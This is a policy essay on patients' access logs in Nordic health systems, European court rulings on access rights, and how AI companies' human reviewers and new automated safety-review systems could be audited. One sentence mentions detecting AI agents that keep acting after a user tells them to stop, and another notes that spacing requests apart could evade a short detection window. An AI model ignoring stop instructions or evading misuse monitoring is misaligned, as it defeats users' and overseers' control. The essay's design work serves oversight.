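Several European countries have built what American hospitals said was impractical, though they had the advantage of national or regional portals.

Estonia's health portal shows patients which professional requested their data, when, and which document the professional viewed, according to *A reference architecture for personal health data spaces*. Norwegian patients have a right to know who has opened their records (*Patient Use and Experience With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*). The hospital trust Helse Stavanger tells patients that it records each time someone reads their information and that they can see who has accessed it (*Your rights regarding the sharing of health information*).

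Uppsala County in Sweden launched a portal for its 350,000 patients in 2012. It includes a "log list" naming all the health care staff who have opened the patient's record. Grünloh, Cajander and Myreteg (2016), in *The Record is Our Work Tool!*, explain that one aim was to let patients spot a neighbor or relative who had no right to open their record. Patients could already request such a list, but the portal made it much easier to get.

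Denmark's version, MinLog ("my log"), shows the time of each look-up and the full name and organization of the person who made it, according to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament. But MinLog covers only systems connected to the national health portal. During the 2021–22 parliamentary session, patients in only two regions could see who had opened their records in the hospitals' own systems. Patients in the other regions could see which pharmacist had checked their prescriptions, for example, but not which nurse had read their hospital notes.

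*Nationwide citizen access to their health data* (Nøhr, Parv and colleagues, 2017) compared Denmark, Estonia and Australia. Estonia and Australia expected citizens to report suspicious activity. Denmark also audited the log files and sent a letter when it suspected abuse, which protects people who never open the log.

### How much misuse patients find

It is hard to find out how many patients look at their logs. Nøhr and colleagues could not provide data on what citizens looked up in the three countries' portals. In the survey *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, 31% of Swedish respondents and 15% of Norwegian respondents didn't know whether someone had seen records they did not want to share. People who regularly checked a complete log should be less uncertain, although a log can't show whether a relative read the record while the patient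 had it open.

About 11% of the 6,157 respondents in Estonia, Finland, Norway and Sweden said someone had seen such records. The question was not limited to hospital staff, so the figure does not measure how often staff snoop.

The Danish figures on complaints are incomplete. From 2009 to 2013, the national health authority reported four improper look-ups of medicine records to the police, and all four people were convicted, according to an answer in parliament. Its successor reported another in 2013. The government did not know how many reports citizens had made to the police themselves. The convictions show that the authority chose strong cases, but not what share of patients' complaints reveal misuse.

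Patients also can't easily notice what a log leaves out, because a patient who doesn't know who opened her record can't tell that a name is missing. From June 2015, a fault kept some look-ups of medicine records from appearing in MinLog. Another document from Folketinget shows that officials believed many of the people who had checked their logs had seen incomplete ones, but nobody had contacted the health data authority about missing entries.

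Serious snooping can also continue for years. According to DKNyt's *Nye tal afslører tusinde ulovlige opslag i patientjournaler*, Denmark's Capital Region and Region Zealand reported a doctor to the police for looking at several thousand people's records without a professional reason. Those are the two regions where patients could see look-ups in the hospitals' systems, although some of the snooping may have happened before they could.

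### What patients misread, and what a complaint costs

Letting people see who opened their records also causes false alarms. Danish patients sometimes see that an unfamiliar pharmacy has opened their medicine record. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen, the health data authority, tells people considering a complaint that their local pharmacy may belong to a larger one, whose name appears in the log.

In January 2022, a member of parliament asked why the Danish Health Authority was looking at citizens' vaccination records. The health ministry replied that it was not, and that the health data authority had made automated "system calls" on behalf of the national infectious disease institute (Sundhedsministeriet, 2022). The log entries looked like visits by a government agency, although nobody had necessarily read the records.

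Complaining has drawbacks for the patient too. Sundhedsdatastyrelsen's *Blanket til anmeldelse af muligt uberettiget opslag i Medicinkortet*, the form for reporting a suspicious look-up of a medicine record, warns that the person complained about will be able to open the record again to investigate and justify the look-up. A patient who complains about an ex-husband may therefore give him another chance to read it. The system also deletes its log of each look-up after two years, so the authority sends people directly to the police if the deletion is less than three months away.

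Staff may dislike a visible log. Grünloh and colleagues interviewed 12 Uppsala physicians about the portal in 2013, about six months after its launch. Some expected it to increase monitoring of doctors and to make patients mistrust them. These were predictions from a small group, but an employer that shows its log to outsiders should expect the same complaint.

### A hospital that could not say who had looked

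In *Case of I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a hospital's failure to keep a usable log of who had read a patient's records. The applicant was a nurse at a Finnish public hospital and also a patient there. She was HIV-positive, and in early 1992 she began to suspect that her colleagues knew. At the time, staff had free access to the patient register. After she told her doctor, the hospital allowed only staff at the clinic treating her to see her records, and it registered her under a false name.

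In 1996 she asked the county authorities to find out who had read her file. The hospital's system kept only the five most recent look-ups, recorded the department instead of the person, and deleted these entries when the file went back to the archive. She sued the health authority and lost. The Finnish appeal court believed her account of her colleagues' hints and remarks, but found no firm evidence that anyone had opened her file unlawfully. It ordered her to pay the other side's legal costs.

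The European court ruled unanimously that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The Finnish courts had asked her to prove something that the hospital's poor records made impossible to prove. The European court said a right to sue for damages was not enough, because patients need "practical and effective protection" that prevents any unauthorized access. It awarded her €8,000 for the harm and about €25,800 towards legal costs.

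The ruling doesn't directly bind a private AI company, because it concerned a public hospital for which the state was responsible. But the court noted that a state may also have to protect people's private lives from one another. A chatbot user would face the same problem as the nurse if a company kept no log of which reviewers read their chats.

### What the Pankki S ruling allows people to learn

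Fifteen years later, another Finnish case decided how much of an existing log people can see. J.M. was an employee and a customer of a bank, Pankki S. In 2014 he learned that other staff had looked at his customer data several times in November and December 2013. The bank later dismissed him. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, began to apply in May 2018. Four days later, he asked the bank who had looked at his data, when and why.

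The bank told him why. Someone with his surname owed money to a customer he advised, and the internal audit department had wanted to know whether J.M. was the debtor, which could have been a conflict of interest. The bank concluded that there was no conflict, but refused to name the employees.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in *Case C-579/21* (2023) that people have a right to know when and why staff looked up their data. They may need a copy of the log for this, because it also shows how often staff looked, which helps them judge whether the stated purpose is true.

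Under the GDPR, a person can get the names of the employees who read their data only if the names are essential for exercising that person's rights, and only after someone has weighed the employees' rights as well. The GDPR lets people find out the "recipients" of their data, but employees who follow their employer's instructions do not count as recipients, and their names in the log are also their own personal data. A person who still has doubts can complain to the data protection regulator, which can demand the log.

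This reasoning protects employees who followed instructions, so it doesn't cover snoopers. The ruling indicates that an employer may have to disclose names when employees acted outside its instructions, according to the law firm Matheson's *CJEU Provides Further Guidance on Scope of the Right of Access*. But the name may be the only clue that an employee did so. If a reviewer reads an ex-girlfriend's chats and the log records a safety review, she would see an ordinary entry and have no grounds for demanding the reviewer's name.

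| | Covers viewing by staff | Names the reader | Gives the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accounting of disclosures | No | Outside recipients only | Yes |
| US access report, proposed in 2011 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Denmark's MinLog | Yes, in connected systems | Yes | Not among the details that Folketinget's document lists |
| EU right of access after Pankki S | Yes | Only if essential | Yes |

The American proposal would have told patients who opened their records but not why, while EU law usually gives the reasons but not the names. Names are more useful for finding an acquaintance who snooped, but patients need the reasons to understand the many legitimate look-ups.

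Countries can offer more than the GDPR guarantees. Denmark's own rules require authorities to show people who looked at their medicine and vaccination records. In a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the government described the task as balancing the protection of employees against patients' basic right to know who treated them and who had access to their records.

### What a chatbot user in the EU can ask for

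The CJEU found that the right of access doesn't depend on an organization's line of business, so it should apply to AI companies. People must send their request to the organization that decides how and why to process their data. For ChatGPT's or Claude's consumer plans, this would normally be the AI company. For a clinic's chatbot built on one of those models, it may be the clinic, which might not know whether the AI company's reviewers have read any of the chats.

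Suppose the man who wrote to ChatGPT about his former colleague lives in Helsinki and really was working on a novel. If reviewers read his chats and dismissed the flag, he could ask OpenAI for the dates and purposes of those reviews. Two safety reviews in the same week in March would make sense, but a third in November, long after the case closed, would give him a reason to complain to the regulator.

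He could probably also learn the name of any outside firm that read the conversation. Under the GDPR, a "recipient" can be a company, whether or not it counts as a third party. The CJEU had already held that people may learn the specific recipients of their data, so an answer such as "trusted service providers" should not be enough. The firm's individual reviewers would probably be protected much like the bank's employees, but the bank ruling only dealt with an organization's own staff. Its application to a freelancer whom the AI company hires directly is even less clear, since a recipient can also be an individual.

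The company must also tell users some things without being asked. In the 2025 ruling that Constantin applied to Project Lily, the EU court judged this duty from the point of view of the organization that collects the data. On that reading, OpenAI can't avoid the duty by removing usernames before contractors see the prompts.

### What a user in the United States can ask for

An ordinary ChatGPT or Claude user can't rely on the accounting right, because HIPAA doesn't normally cover AI companies. Even if it did, the accounting would not show when the company's own employees read a chat. State privacy laws may let some users request data that a company holds about them, but that data may or may not include a log of who read it.

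Some of Anthropic's business customers can use Access Transparency to get records of staff access, which omit employees' names. It is unclear whether any individual user has obtained such a record from an AI company. A user in the EU could test this by asking a company for the date and purpose of each time a person read their chats, and for any outside recipients.

### Telling users without alerting a suspect

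If the man in Helsinki were planning an ambush instead of a novel, promptly telling him that someone had read his chats could lead him to delete evidence, move to another chatbot or attack sooner.

American hospitals already have a procedure for a similar conflict. When law enforcement asks a hospital to delay an accounting because of an ongoing investigation, the hospital must withhold the information. The 2011 proposal would have kept this delay and made clear that the hospital still had to list all other disclosures, then add the missing ones once the delay ended. The accounting also includes disclosures made to avert a serious threat to health or safety, so a patient whose hospital warned the police about him can eventually find out if he asks.

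In the EU, a company may have less freedom to decide when to withhold an answer. The GDPR lets member states restrict the right of access by law, but the CJEU saw no sign that such a law applied to the bank. Without such a law, an AI company could argue that an answer would endanger somebody else, such as the former colleague, because the right of access is not supposed to harm other people's rights. The court added, however, that this should not lead a company to withhold all information.

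The wording of a refusal can also reveal an investigation. If a company gave most users a list of the times someone read their chats but told a few that it could not comment, those few would know they were under investigation. The company could avoid this by telling all users that the list may omit readings connected with open cases.

Delayed notice would help most when a reviewer has dismissed the flag, because there is then no investigation to protect. The main risk is that people who want to evade the safety system could send test messages and see which ones lead to a notice. A delay of a few months would slow them down, and they would learn less about what caused the flag if the notice gave only the date of the reading.

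A notice can also reach the wrong person. If a woman has asked a chatbot how to leave a violent husband, he might see an email about a safety review. HHS recognized a related danger in 2011, when it proposed leaving child abuse reports out of the accounting. Hospitals had worried that a parent who learned of a report might harm the employee who made it.

Withholding names from users is easier to justify for safety reviewers than for bank employees, because reviewers help decide whether to ban people or report them to the police, and some of those people are violent. But without names, users can't tell whether a reviewer is someone they know. A company could partly address this by giving each reviewer a fixed code, so that a user who saw "reviewer 17" six times in four months could ask why. Users could also ask the company's privacy office to check whether a specific person they feared had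 opened their chats, though they would have to trust the answer.

A company could **publish totals** showing how many flagged conversations people read, how many of those flags they dismissed and how many readings turned out to be improper. These totals would not alert suspects or name reviewers, but users could not learn anything about their own chats from them. As with hospitals, a low count of improper readings could also mean that the company rarely checked.

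## Can safety review do without human readers?

For large business customers, safety review can mostly do without readers at the AI company. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced systems in which software looks for misuse and their staff don't normally read the prompts. Someone who works for the customer often still reads what the software flags, and may know the person who wrote it. On consumer accounts, the AI companies' own reviewers still read flagged chats, and some of these reviews have led to calls to the police.

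### Removing access instead of policing it

People can still open records that are protected by logs, warnings and audits. The 444 employees in the warning-email trial opened patients' records while a monitoring system was running, and no hospital knows how much snooping its system misses. If a company gave reviewers no way to open conversations, it wouldn't need to detect snooping by them.

Hospitals can't remove human access entirely, because a doctor has to read a record to treat the patient, and staff have postponed work when they couldn't get access. A chatbot can answer a question without anyone at the company reading it. If the company can't decrypt a conversation, curious employees can't read it, and the company can't leak it in readable form to a hacker or a tabloid.

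The main obstacle to safety review without human readers has been misuse that shows up only across many requests. The safety software OpenAI already used under zero data retention checks each interaction separately, so it misses such patterns. After many customers refused Anthropic's 30-day rule, both companies looked for a way to compare requests over time without letting their own staff see them.

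### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing on August 19. Suppose someone steals an engineering firm's password for OpenAI's API. On Monday the thief asks how a certain login system works, on Wednesday about its known flaws, and on Friday for a program that tests passwords. The system would handle this as follows:

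1. The firm's prompts and responses stay in storage that the firm controls.
2. OpenAI's software examines the related requests together.
3. If it finds a risk, the firm receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of the alert and its severity.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The firm looks up the requests in its own records. It can share them with OpenAI if it wants to appeal or help an investigation.

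OpenAI also wants to detect AI agents that go wrong without any human attacker, for example by continuing to act after the user has told them to stop.

In the preview, OpenAI described a second option, still in development, in which it would store the content but the customer would hold the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff would have no copy of them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September.

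By late November, OpenAI listed both options in its developer documentation and cited an appendix of the white paper. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention, and those who choose the first option must set up their own storage. OpenAI calls the second option Private Retention, formerly "Eyes Off", and can impose it on specific customers for certain models after written notice. It then keeps their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. The documentation's description of this option leaves out who holds the keys, which was the most reassuring detail in the August version.

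OpenAI has also reserved the right to bring human readers back. Under a third arrangement, Safety Retention, it can withdraw zero data retention from a customer for certain models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. The customer gets written notice first.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its system on September 1, 2026. Customers can keep the activity data in their own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google, with their own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's software analyzes a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or use of stolen passwords. It sends the flags directly to the customer, whose staff decide what to do.

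Anthropic wrote that human review of flags still adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Many customers agreed but wanted their own employees to do it, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or drug safety reports.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the length of the rolling window is not public. An attacker who spaces requests far enough apart could evade detection if the window is short, but a longer window keeps more private text in storage.

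Customers must turn on customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately. A bank could therefore store its own logs without choosing fully automated review, and the announcement does not explain who would read the flags in that case. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until the system was ready. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company opened the system as a public beta in late November.

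| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With the customer, or encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | In the customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses this |
| Who runs the detection | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who receives an alert | The customer in full; OpenAI gets the category and severity | The customer |
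| Can the company's staff still read content? | Yes, if the customer shares it, the law requires it, or an image may show child abuse | Not required under fully automated review |
| Status in late November 2026 | Listed in the developer documentation | Public beta |

In both systems, the AI company's software still reads the text. Encryption protects stored data, but the software can only judge a prompt in readable form, and employees write and update that software. An engineer able to change the signal to include a few lines of the prompt could restore the access that the design removed. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* noted that keeping data from staff does not keep it from the company's systems, and that neither company had explained how its software reads the data. Until outside auditors examine that software, customers are trusting a design instead of a team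 of reviewers. This is probably an improvement, since one design is easier to inspect than the daily conduct of many people.

### The customer's reviewers can snoop too

With Anthropic's system, the customer must provide staff to review a queue of alerts, according to Help Net Security. This shifts the risk of snooping to the customer and, in one respect, increases it.

A reviewer at an AI company usually reads strangers' conversations, while a security analyst at a bank reads those of colleagues. An employee might ask the bank's chatbot about a lump she has found, then trigger a flag by using the same account for legitimate security testing. The analyst who opens her recent activity may sit two desks away. Hospitals have the same problem when their own staff become patients.

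The employee may also have more to fear from her manager reading her conversations than from a stranger at Anthropic doing so, because only the manager would have a use for learning, for instance, that she was looking for another job.

Large banks are better prepared than most organizations to handle these alerts. They have monitored their own staff for years, and their reviewers already have training and clearance. At a small software company, the alerts may go to the person who runs the computers, and that person may also control the log of who read what. Anthropic's Access Transparency service would not show what that person read, because it reports only what Anthropic's staff view.

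The customer may also have reasons to ignore an alert. For example, a firm might prefer not to know that a salesperson who brings in a fifth of its revenue is using Claude to commit fraud. OpenAI at least receives a category and a severity, so it can act against the account even if the customer does nothing. In its announcement, Anthropic does not say whether it receives a similar signal or what happens if a customer leaves a flag unread.

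### Where the AI company's staff still read

Neither system covers ordinary consumers. ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing data settings, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, and zero data retention never applied to them.

A practical reason for this is that both designs send the alert to the customer, who in a business is usually not the person who typed the prompt. On a consumer plan they are the same person, so if the man who wrote to ChatGPT about his former colleague were planning an ambush, the alert would go to him.

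A company could send an alert to someone the user has chosen rather than to a human reviewer. OpenAI said in April that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, who would be notified when the user might need support. This could help someone in despair, but it is less suited to threats against others, since the trusted contact could be the intended victim or an accomplice.

Suspected images of child sexual abuse get human review even on business accounts. OpenAI's software scans images and files that customers submit to the main parts of its API. If it detects possible abuse, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even under zero data retention or Private Safety Processing. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. A classifier could easily mistake a parent's photograph of a toddler's rash for such material. Having a person check the photograph can spare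 the family a police investigation, but it also means that a stranger sees it.

Appeals are another exception. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff see the content in an appeal only if the customer shares it. Consumers have less control because OpenAI already holds their chats. OpenAI tells users only that it "may" reassess a decision if they appeal.

### Two threats that Anthropic reported to the police

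Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police in 2026 over threats of violence. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) compiles the details from local and technology news reports.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed he had bought an AR-15 and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told The San Francisco Standard, which had obtained the police report, that he had been joking. When the paper published its story on September 4, the police had not arrested or charged him.

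About six weeks after the first case, a woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she would shoot up the county sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. According to her arrest report, Anthropic's software flagged both messages. Reviewers then read them because of their severity, and the company alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faced a felony charge. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude as a diary.

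These cases are weaker evidence for human review than they seem. Both messages were explicit, so software could probably have picked them out without human help. It was harder to judge whether the writers meant what they said, because reviewers have only the text, and a joke, a diary entry and a plan can use the same words. Earlier chats may have helped the reviewers decide, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic has not published the threshold it used in either case.

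Human review may also have delayed the response. More than three and a half days passed between the San Francisco message and the call to the police. The public timeline doesn't show whether the message was flagged late, whether the flag sat unread over the weekend, or whether staff spent the time deciding. If the threat had been real, the man would have had the whole weekend to act on it.

Anthropic was also judging a threat against its own chief executive, so its staff had good reason to take the message seriously but were not neutral about it.

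Users can't easily find out how such decisions work. Brinsa describes a November paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. They examined what Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu publish about users who seek help with violence. They found clear rules for users but very little about who inside each company handles a violation.

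They also questioned the companies' models. Two versions of Claude replied that they had no way to report a conversation, which is correct but leaves out the monitoring around the model. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 replied that threats of violence automatically go to human moderators in real time. Under the English terms for a preview of ERNIE Bot, however, the operator may review content but is not required to. A user who relied on either chatbot's answer could be badly wrong about whether anyone was reading the conversation.

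### What a reader adds, in numbers

An invented example shows what a company gives up if it removes reviewers from decisions about reporting users to the police. Suppose software checks 10 million conversations, 20 of which contain a real plan for violence. It catches 18 of these and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, or about 1,000 people. The company could send every flagged conversation to the police, or have a reviewer read each one first. Suppose the reviewer refers 2% of the flagged innocent users to the police and wrongly dismisses three of the 18 real plans.

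| | Software alone | Software and a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that a reviewer reads | 0 | 1,018 |
| Innocent people reported to the police | 1,000 | 20 |
| Real plans reported | 18 | 15 |
| Real plans missed | 2 | 5 |

Using a reviewer spares 980 people a visit from the police, but it also means that a stranger reads 1,018 private conversations and three more plans are missed. The police would also take the referrals more seriously, since 15 of 35 would be real instead of 18 of 1,018.

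The added risk of snooping is small by comparison. If one reading in 10,000 were improper, the rate assumed earlier for hospital records, 1,018 readings would include about 0.1 improper ones on average. At 100 times that rate, they would include about 10. A wrongful police report would probably be worse for most people than a reviewer reading their chat, so the case for a human reader is strong when the next step is a call to the police.

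The case for having a person read the conversation is much weaker when the next step is a warning. A user who receives a mistaken warning may be briefly annoyed, and many would prefer that to having someone read the conversation. Bans fall between warnings and more serious steps, because losing an account can be trivial for some people but mean losing their work for others.

Exposure also depends on how many people read each conversation. If two people read all 1,018 flagged conversations, the exposure doubles. If the second person reads only the 35 that the first wants to refer, it rises by about 3%, and the second reader can still catch wrongful referrals.

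### Errors that nobody reads

Software's mistakes are hard to correct if nobody is allowed to read the conversations it judged. When OpenAI receives a signal with only a category and a severity, its staff can't tell a criminal from a security researcher. The customer can tell, but has to hand over the conversation to prove it. A law firm whose client files triggered a flag may not be able to do that without breaching its duty of confidentiality. So the customers who most need privacy may find it hardest to appeal a flag.

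Appeals have uncovered mistaken bans at Anthropic, but the company has not published how many of them a person had approved. Human review does not guarantee that a ban is correct, but a reviewer can write down a reason, which someone else can later compare with the conversation.

Removing readers may also slow improvements to the software. Microsoft's reviewers confirm or correct the classification of each exchange they read, and a company can use such corrections to find its classifiers' errors. Under the new systems, a company would learn of a false alarm mainly when a customer complained, and customers who find an alert silly may just close it.

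Human reviewers are less useful for finding what the software misses, because they mostly read what it has already flagged. They may come across a second threat in the surrounding messages, but normally no one reads an unflagged conversation. Under Private Retention, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests alongside the flagged content for automated safety review. A better classifier could later find threats in that sample that the first one missed, without anyone reading the rest of the sample.

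## What would a review system built on these lessons look like?

The system would give reviewers assigned cases instead of a search box. Each case would start from a flag, give access to only the chats the reviewer needs, and close once the reviewer had decided. The design below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. Some parts rest on hospital evidence, others on how cloud companies control their own engineers' access, and a few only on reasoning.

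### One flagged chat, from start to finish

Suppose the man who wrote about his former colleague has a consumer account with a company that uses this design. At 4:40 on a Tuesday afternoon, he asks the chatbot when the colleague's office empties and adds that he will be waiting in the parking lot that night. A classifier flags the message as a threat of violence.

The system opens case 5521 and assigns it at random to a reviewer on shift, recorded in the log as reviewer 17. She can't pick her cases or search for a user by name. The system records the case number as the reason for everything she opens, so she doesn't have to type one. Google's guide to designing secure systems recommends this kind of reason because software can check whether the data someone opened belongs to the case they cited. Free text is much harder to check, and some Norwegian hospital systems accepted a single character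 as a reason.

Reviewer 17 sees the man as "User A". Software has removed his name, email address and employer, and reduced his location to a time zone. If she bans him, the system applies the ban without showing her whose account it is. These measures make it harder, though not impossible, for her to look him up afterwards.

The reviewer first reads the flagged message and the 20 messages before it. They contain complaints about the colleague and nothing to suggest fiction, so she records a possible attack that evening. The number 20 is a guess, and a company could improve on it by counting how often reviewers changed their minds after reading more.

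Next, she requests User A's chats from the past 60 days that mention the colleague or a weapon, and software finds six out of 140. If the flag gave her access to his whole account, she could also read his chats about his divorce.

Earlier messages can matter a great deal. The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend. He listed places she often went and described waiting for her in a gym's parking lot. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and told the FBI, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. He had also told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, so even a long history may not show whether a person is armed.

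A second, randomly selected reviewer has to approve the request for the six chats. Google's guide warns that an employee may feel unable to refuse a manager or someone standing over their desk. A randomly chosen colleague should find it easier to say no, and the privacy office can audit a share of the approvals.

By 4:55 nobody has answered, and the office may soon empty, so Reviewer 17 uses the urgent override. She selects "possible attack within 24 hours" and marks the sentence that worries her, which gives a checker something to verify. The six chats then open for one hour. Unlike records at the University Hospital of North Norway, they open only to the person who used the override.

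One of the chats, from three weeks earlier, contains two chapters of a novel in which a dismissed accountant follows a former colleague to a parking lot. Someone planning an ambush could claim to be writing fiction, so chapters written weeks before the flag are better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Because the stakes are high, a second reviewer reads the threat and the chapters and agrees to dismiss the flag. If the reviewers had judged the threat real, a separate referral officer would have looked up the man's name and called the police.

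The log now contains these entries:

| Time | Action | Reason that the system attached |
|---|---|---|
| 4:43 | Reviewer 17 opened the flagged message and the 20 before it | Case 5521, violence flag |
| 4:49 | Reviewer 17 requested six earlier chats | Case 5521, context |
| 4:55 | Reviewer 17 used the override and opened the six chats | Case 5521, possible attack within 24 hours |
| 5:10 | Reviewer 31 opened the flagged message and one earlier chat | Case 5521, second opinion |
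| 5:16 | Reviewer 31 confirmed the dismissal, and the system closed the case | Case 5521, decision |

The log is tamper-evident, and the privacy office keeps the signed statements where the safety team can't access them. On Wednesday, someone in that office checks the override, as they do every override. They compare the log with the request and read the marked sentence, but open the chats only if they find a discrepancy. Checking every override is practical only while overrides are rare. If reviewers needed them as often as Norwegian hospital staff did, for about one record in six, the company should add approvers or redesign the normal rules.

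If the checker couldn't find a reason for one of reviewer 17's accesses, the reviewer would get a question about it the same day, because emails sent promptly worked well in the American hospital trial.

Three months later, the man logs in and sees a notice that reviewers 17 and 31 read parts of his chats on that Tuesday for a safety review and took no action. The delay makes it harder for people to test the safety system, and someone else in his household is less likely to see a notice inside the account than an email.

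### Why a queue gives AI companies an advantage

Hospitals usually have to infer the reason for an access afterwards because, as Fabbri and LeFevre argued, entering one each time would burden staff too much. In the proposed system, the reason exists before the reviewer opens anything, and nobody has to type or guess it.

A company could therefore stop letting reviewers search conversations freely. Google's guide describes how to do this gradually in customer service, where a new company may let every representative see every record. The company first blocks access by default and allows it only for representatives with an open ticket. Later, it limits them to the records of the customer on the ticket, and then to particular data for a limited time.

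For safety review, software could check that every conversation a reviewer reads belongs to an account in an open case assigned to that reviewer. The privacy office could then investigate every reading that fails the check. Hospitals can't do this because so much of their work is unrecorded.

The rule works only if other legitimate work gets case numbers too. Google Cloud (2020) lists four reasons for its staff to open customer data: support that a customer requested, outages, legal requests from third parties, and reviews that Google starts itself. An AI company also has appeals to handle. If engineers had to fix faults without a case number, the conversations they read for repairs would fill the list of unexplained readings and hide the snooping.

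### How a reviewer could still snoop

A reviewer who can create cases can use the queue to get a false reason for access. Suppose a reviewer sends the company an anonymous tip about his ex-girlfriend's account. With 40 reviewers and random assignment, he has a 2.5% chance of getting the case. If he sends five tips and the system treats each as a new case, his chance rises to about 12%. The system should send every later tip about an account to the reviewer who got the first one, so that extra tips don't raise his chance.

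Reassignment needs a similar rule, because a supervisor who can choose who receives a case can give it to a friend or take it herself. Reviewers should be able to hand a case back, but the system should assign the next reviewer.

A reviewer with a genuine case can also read more than it requires. A request for every chat containing the word "she", for example, might open most of an account. The approver should see how many chats a request would open before agreeing to it. The privacy office could compare how much reviewers read when handling similar cases, though it shouldn't treat the most thorough one as a suspect for that reason alone. Access should end with the case, so that a reviewer can't use earlier access to justify opening the account again.

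Sometimes a reviewer will recognize the user from details in the conversation. She should then stop reading and hand the case back, without facing a penalty or having to fill out a long form. If she keeps reading and tells no one, the log will look normal.

Software also cannot stop a reviewer from photographing the screen. A faint pattern containing her reviewer number might help trace a leaked photograph, but it would not help with what she remembers or copies by hand. A room without phones would be a stronger safeguard, but it would rule out working from home. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 content moderators who worked for international contractors, 85.5% of whom worked at home at least part of the time. A company could reserve the phone-free room for the most sensitive cases.

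### What random re-review can catch

If the company also picks a random 5% of all readings for a second look, an improper reading has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance that ten improper readings are all left out is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance of sampling at least one is about 40%. If the company checks a share *s* of readings and someone makes *n* improper ones, the chance of sampling at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*.

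| Share checked | 1 improper reading | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

Random checks would probably catch a reviewer who browsed strangers' chats every week, but a 5% sample would have had an 86% chance of missing the Nottingham doctor, who opened three victims' records during one night shift.

These are the chances that checkers sample an improper reading, which they may not recognize as improper. If they recognized only half of the improper readings they saw, the chance of catching someone who made ten would fall from 40% to 22%.

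A person who wants to know one thing about one user may need to look only once. The company would have to check 90% of all readings to have a 90% chance of sampling that look. It therefore needs other controls against targeted snooping, mainly the lack of a search box, random assignment and rules about conflicts of interest. It should also check every override, every reassignment and every case that began with an outside tip. The notice to the user may also help, since a former partner of the snooper might find the date suspicious.

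Re-review can further reduce a user's privacy by showing the same chat to another stranger. Checkers should therefore start with the log and read the text only if they still have doubts. This would miss a reviewer who opened the right chats for the wrong reason, so checkers would still have to read a small part of the sample in full.

### Rules for conflicts, fame and privileged staff

Reviewers could privately list the email addresses and phone numbers of relatives, former partners and others whose cases they shouldn't get. The software could store these as hashes made with a secret key, so that managers couldn't casually read the list. The list would miss an ex-husband who had opened an account with a new email address. Keeping reviewers away from cases in their own area would prevent some of the matches the list misses.

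The company can also have a conflict of interest, such as when someone threatens its chief executive or a journalist who has criticized it. In these cases, a reviewer outside the company should give the second opinion.

Famous users' accounts need a restricted queue with a few named reviewers, and the privacy office should review every access. Ordinary reviewers shouldn't see which accounts are in the queue, since a "celebrity" label would draw attention to them. After a widely reported attack, the company should move the suspect's and victims' accounts there within hours. At the Nottingham trust, normal procedures missed the snooping for about 20 months.

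Contractors should use the same software as employees, and their accounts should expire unless the AI company renews them every week. The company should also check contractors' logs itself and give them a way to complain to it directly. For *Beyond Content Exposure*, Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 current and former moderators who had worked for outsourcing firms in Africa. One said that when a client's representative visited, the project manager would follow him even to the toilet so that he couldn't talk to workers. An AI company that relied on such a firm's managers to report snooping might receive few reports.

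Administrators are a harder problem, because they can reach the database beneath the review software. Two people should have to approve any direct reading of chats, and the people who maintain the database should not also control the log. Companies still need an emergency route in case the access system breaks. Google's guide advises them to restrict this route to very few people, monitor every use closely and test it regularly.

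Someone also has to audit the reviewers. Google uses both colleagues and a central team for audits. Colleagues know the work well enough to notice when someone repeatedly opens something they don't need, but friendship may make them lenient. A central team can see patterns across the company and set hidden tripwires. At Google Cloud, security teams separate from the engineers were the first to investigate suspected violations. For safety review, colleagues could explain whether a request made sense, and the privacy office could decide whether it was misuse.

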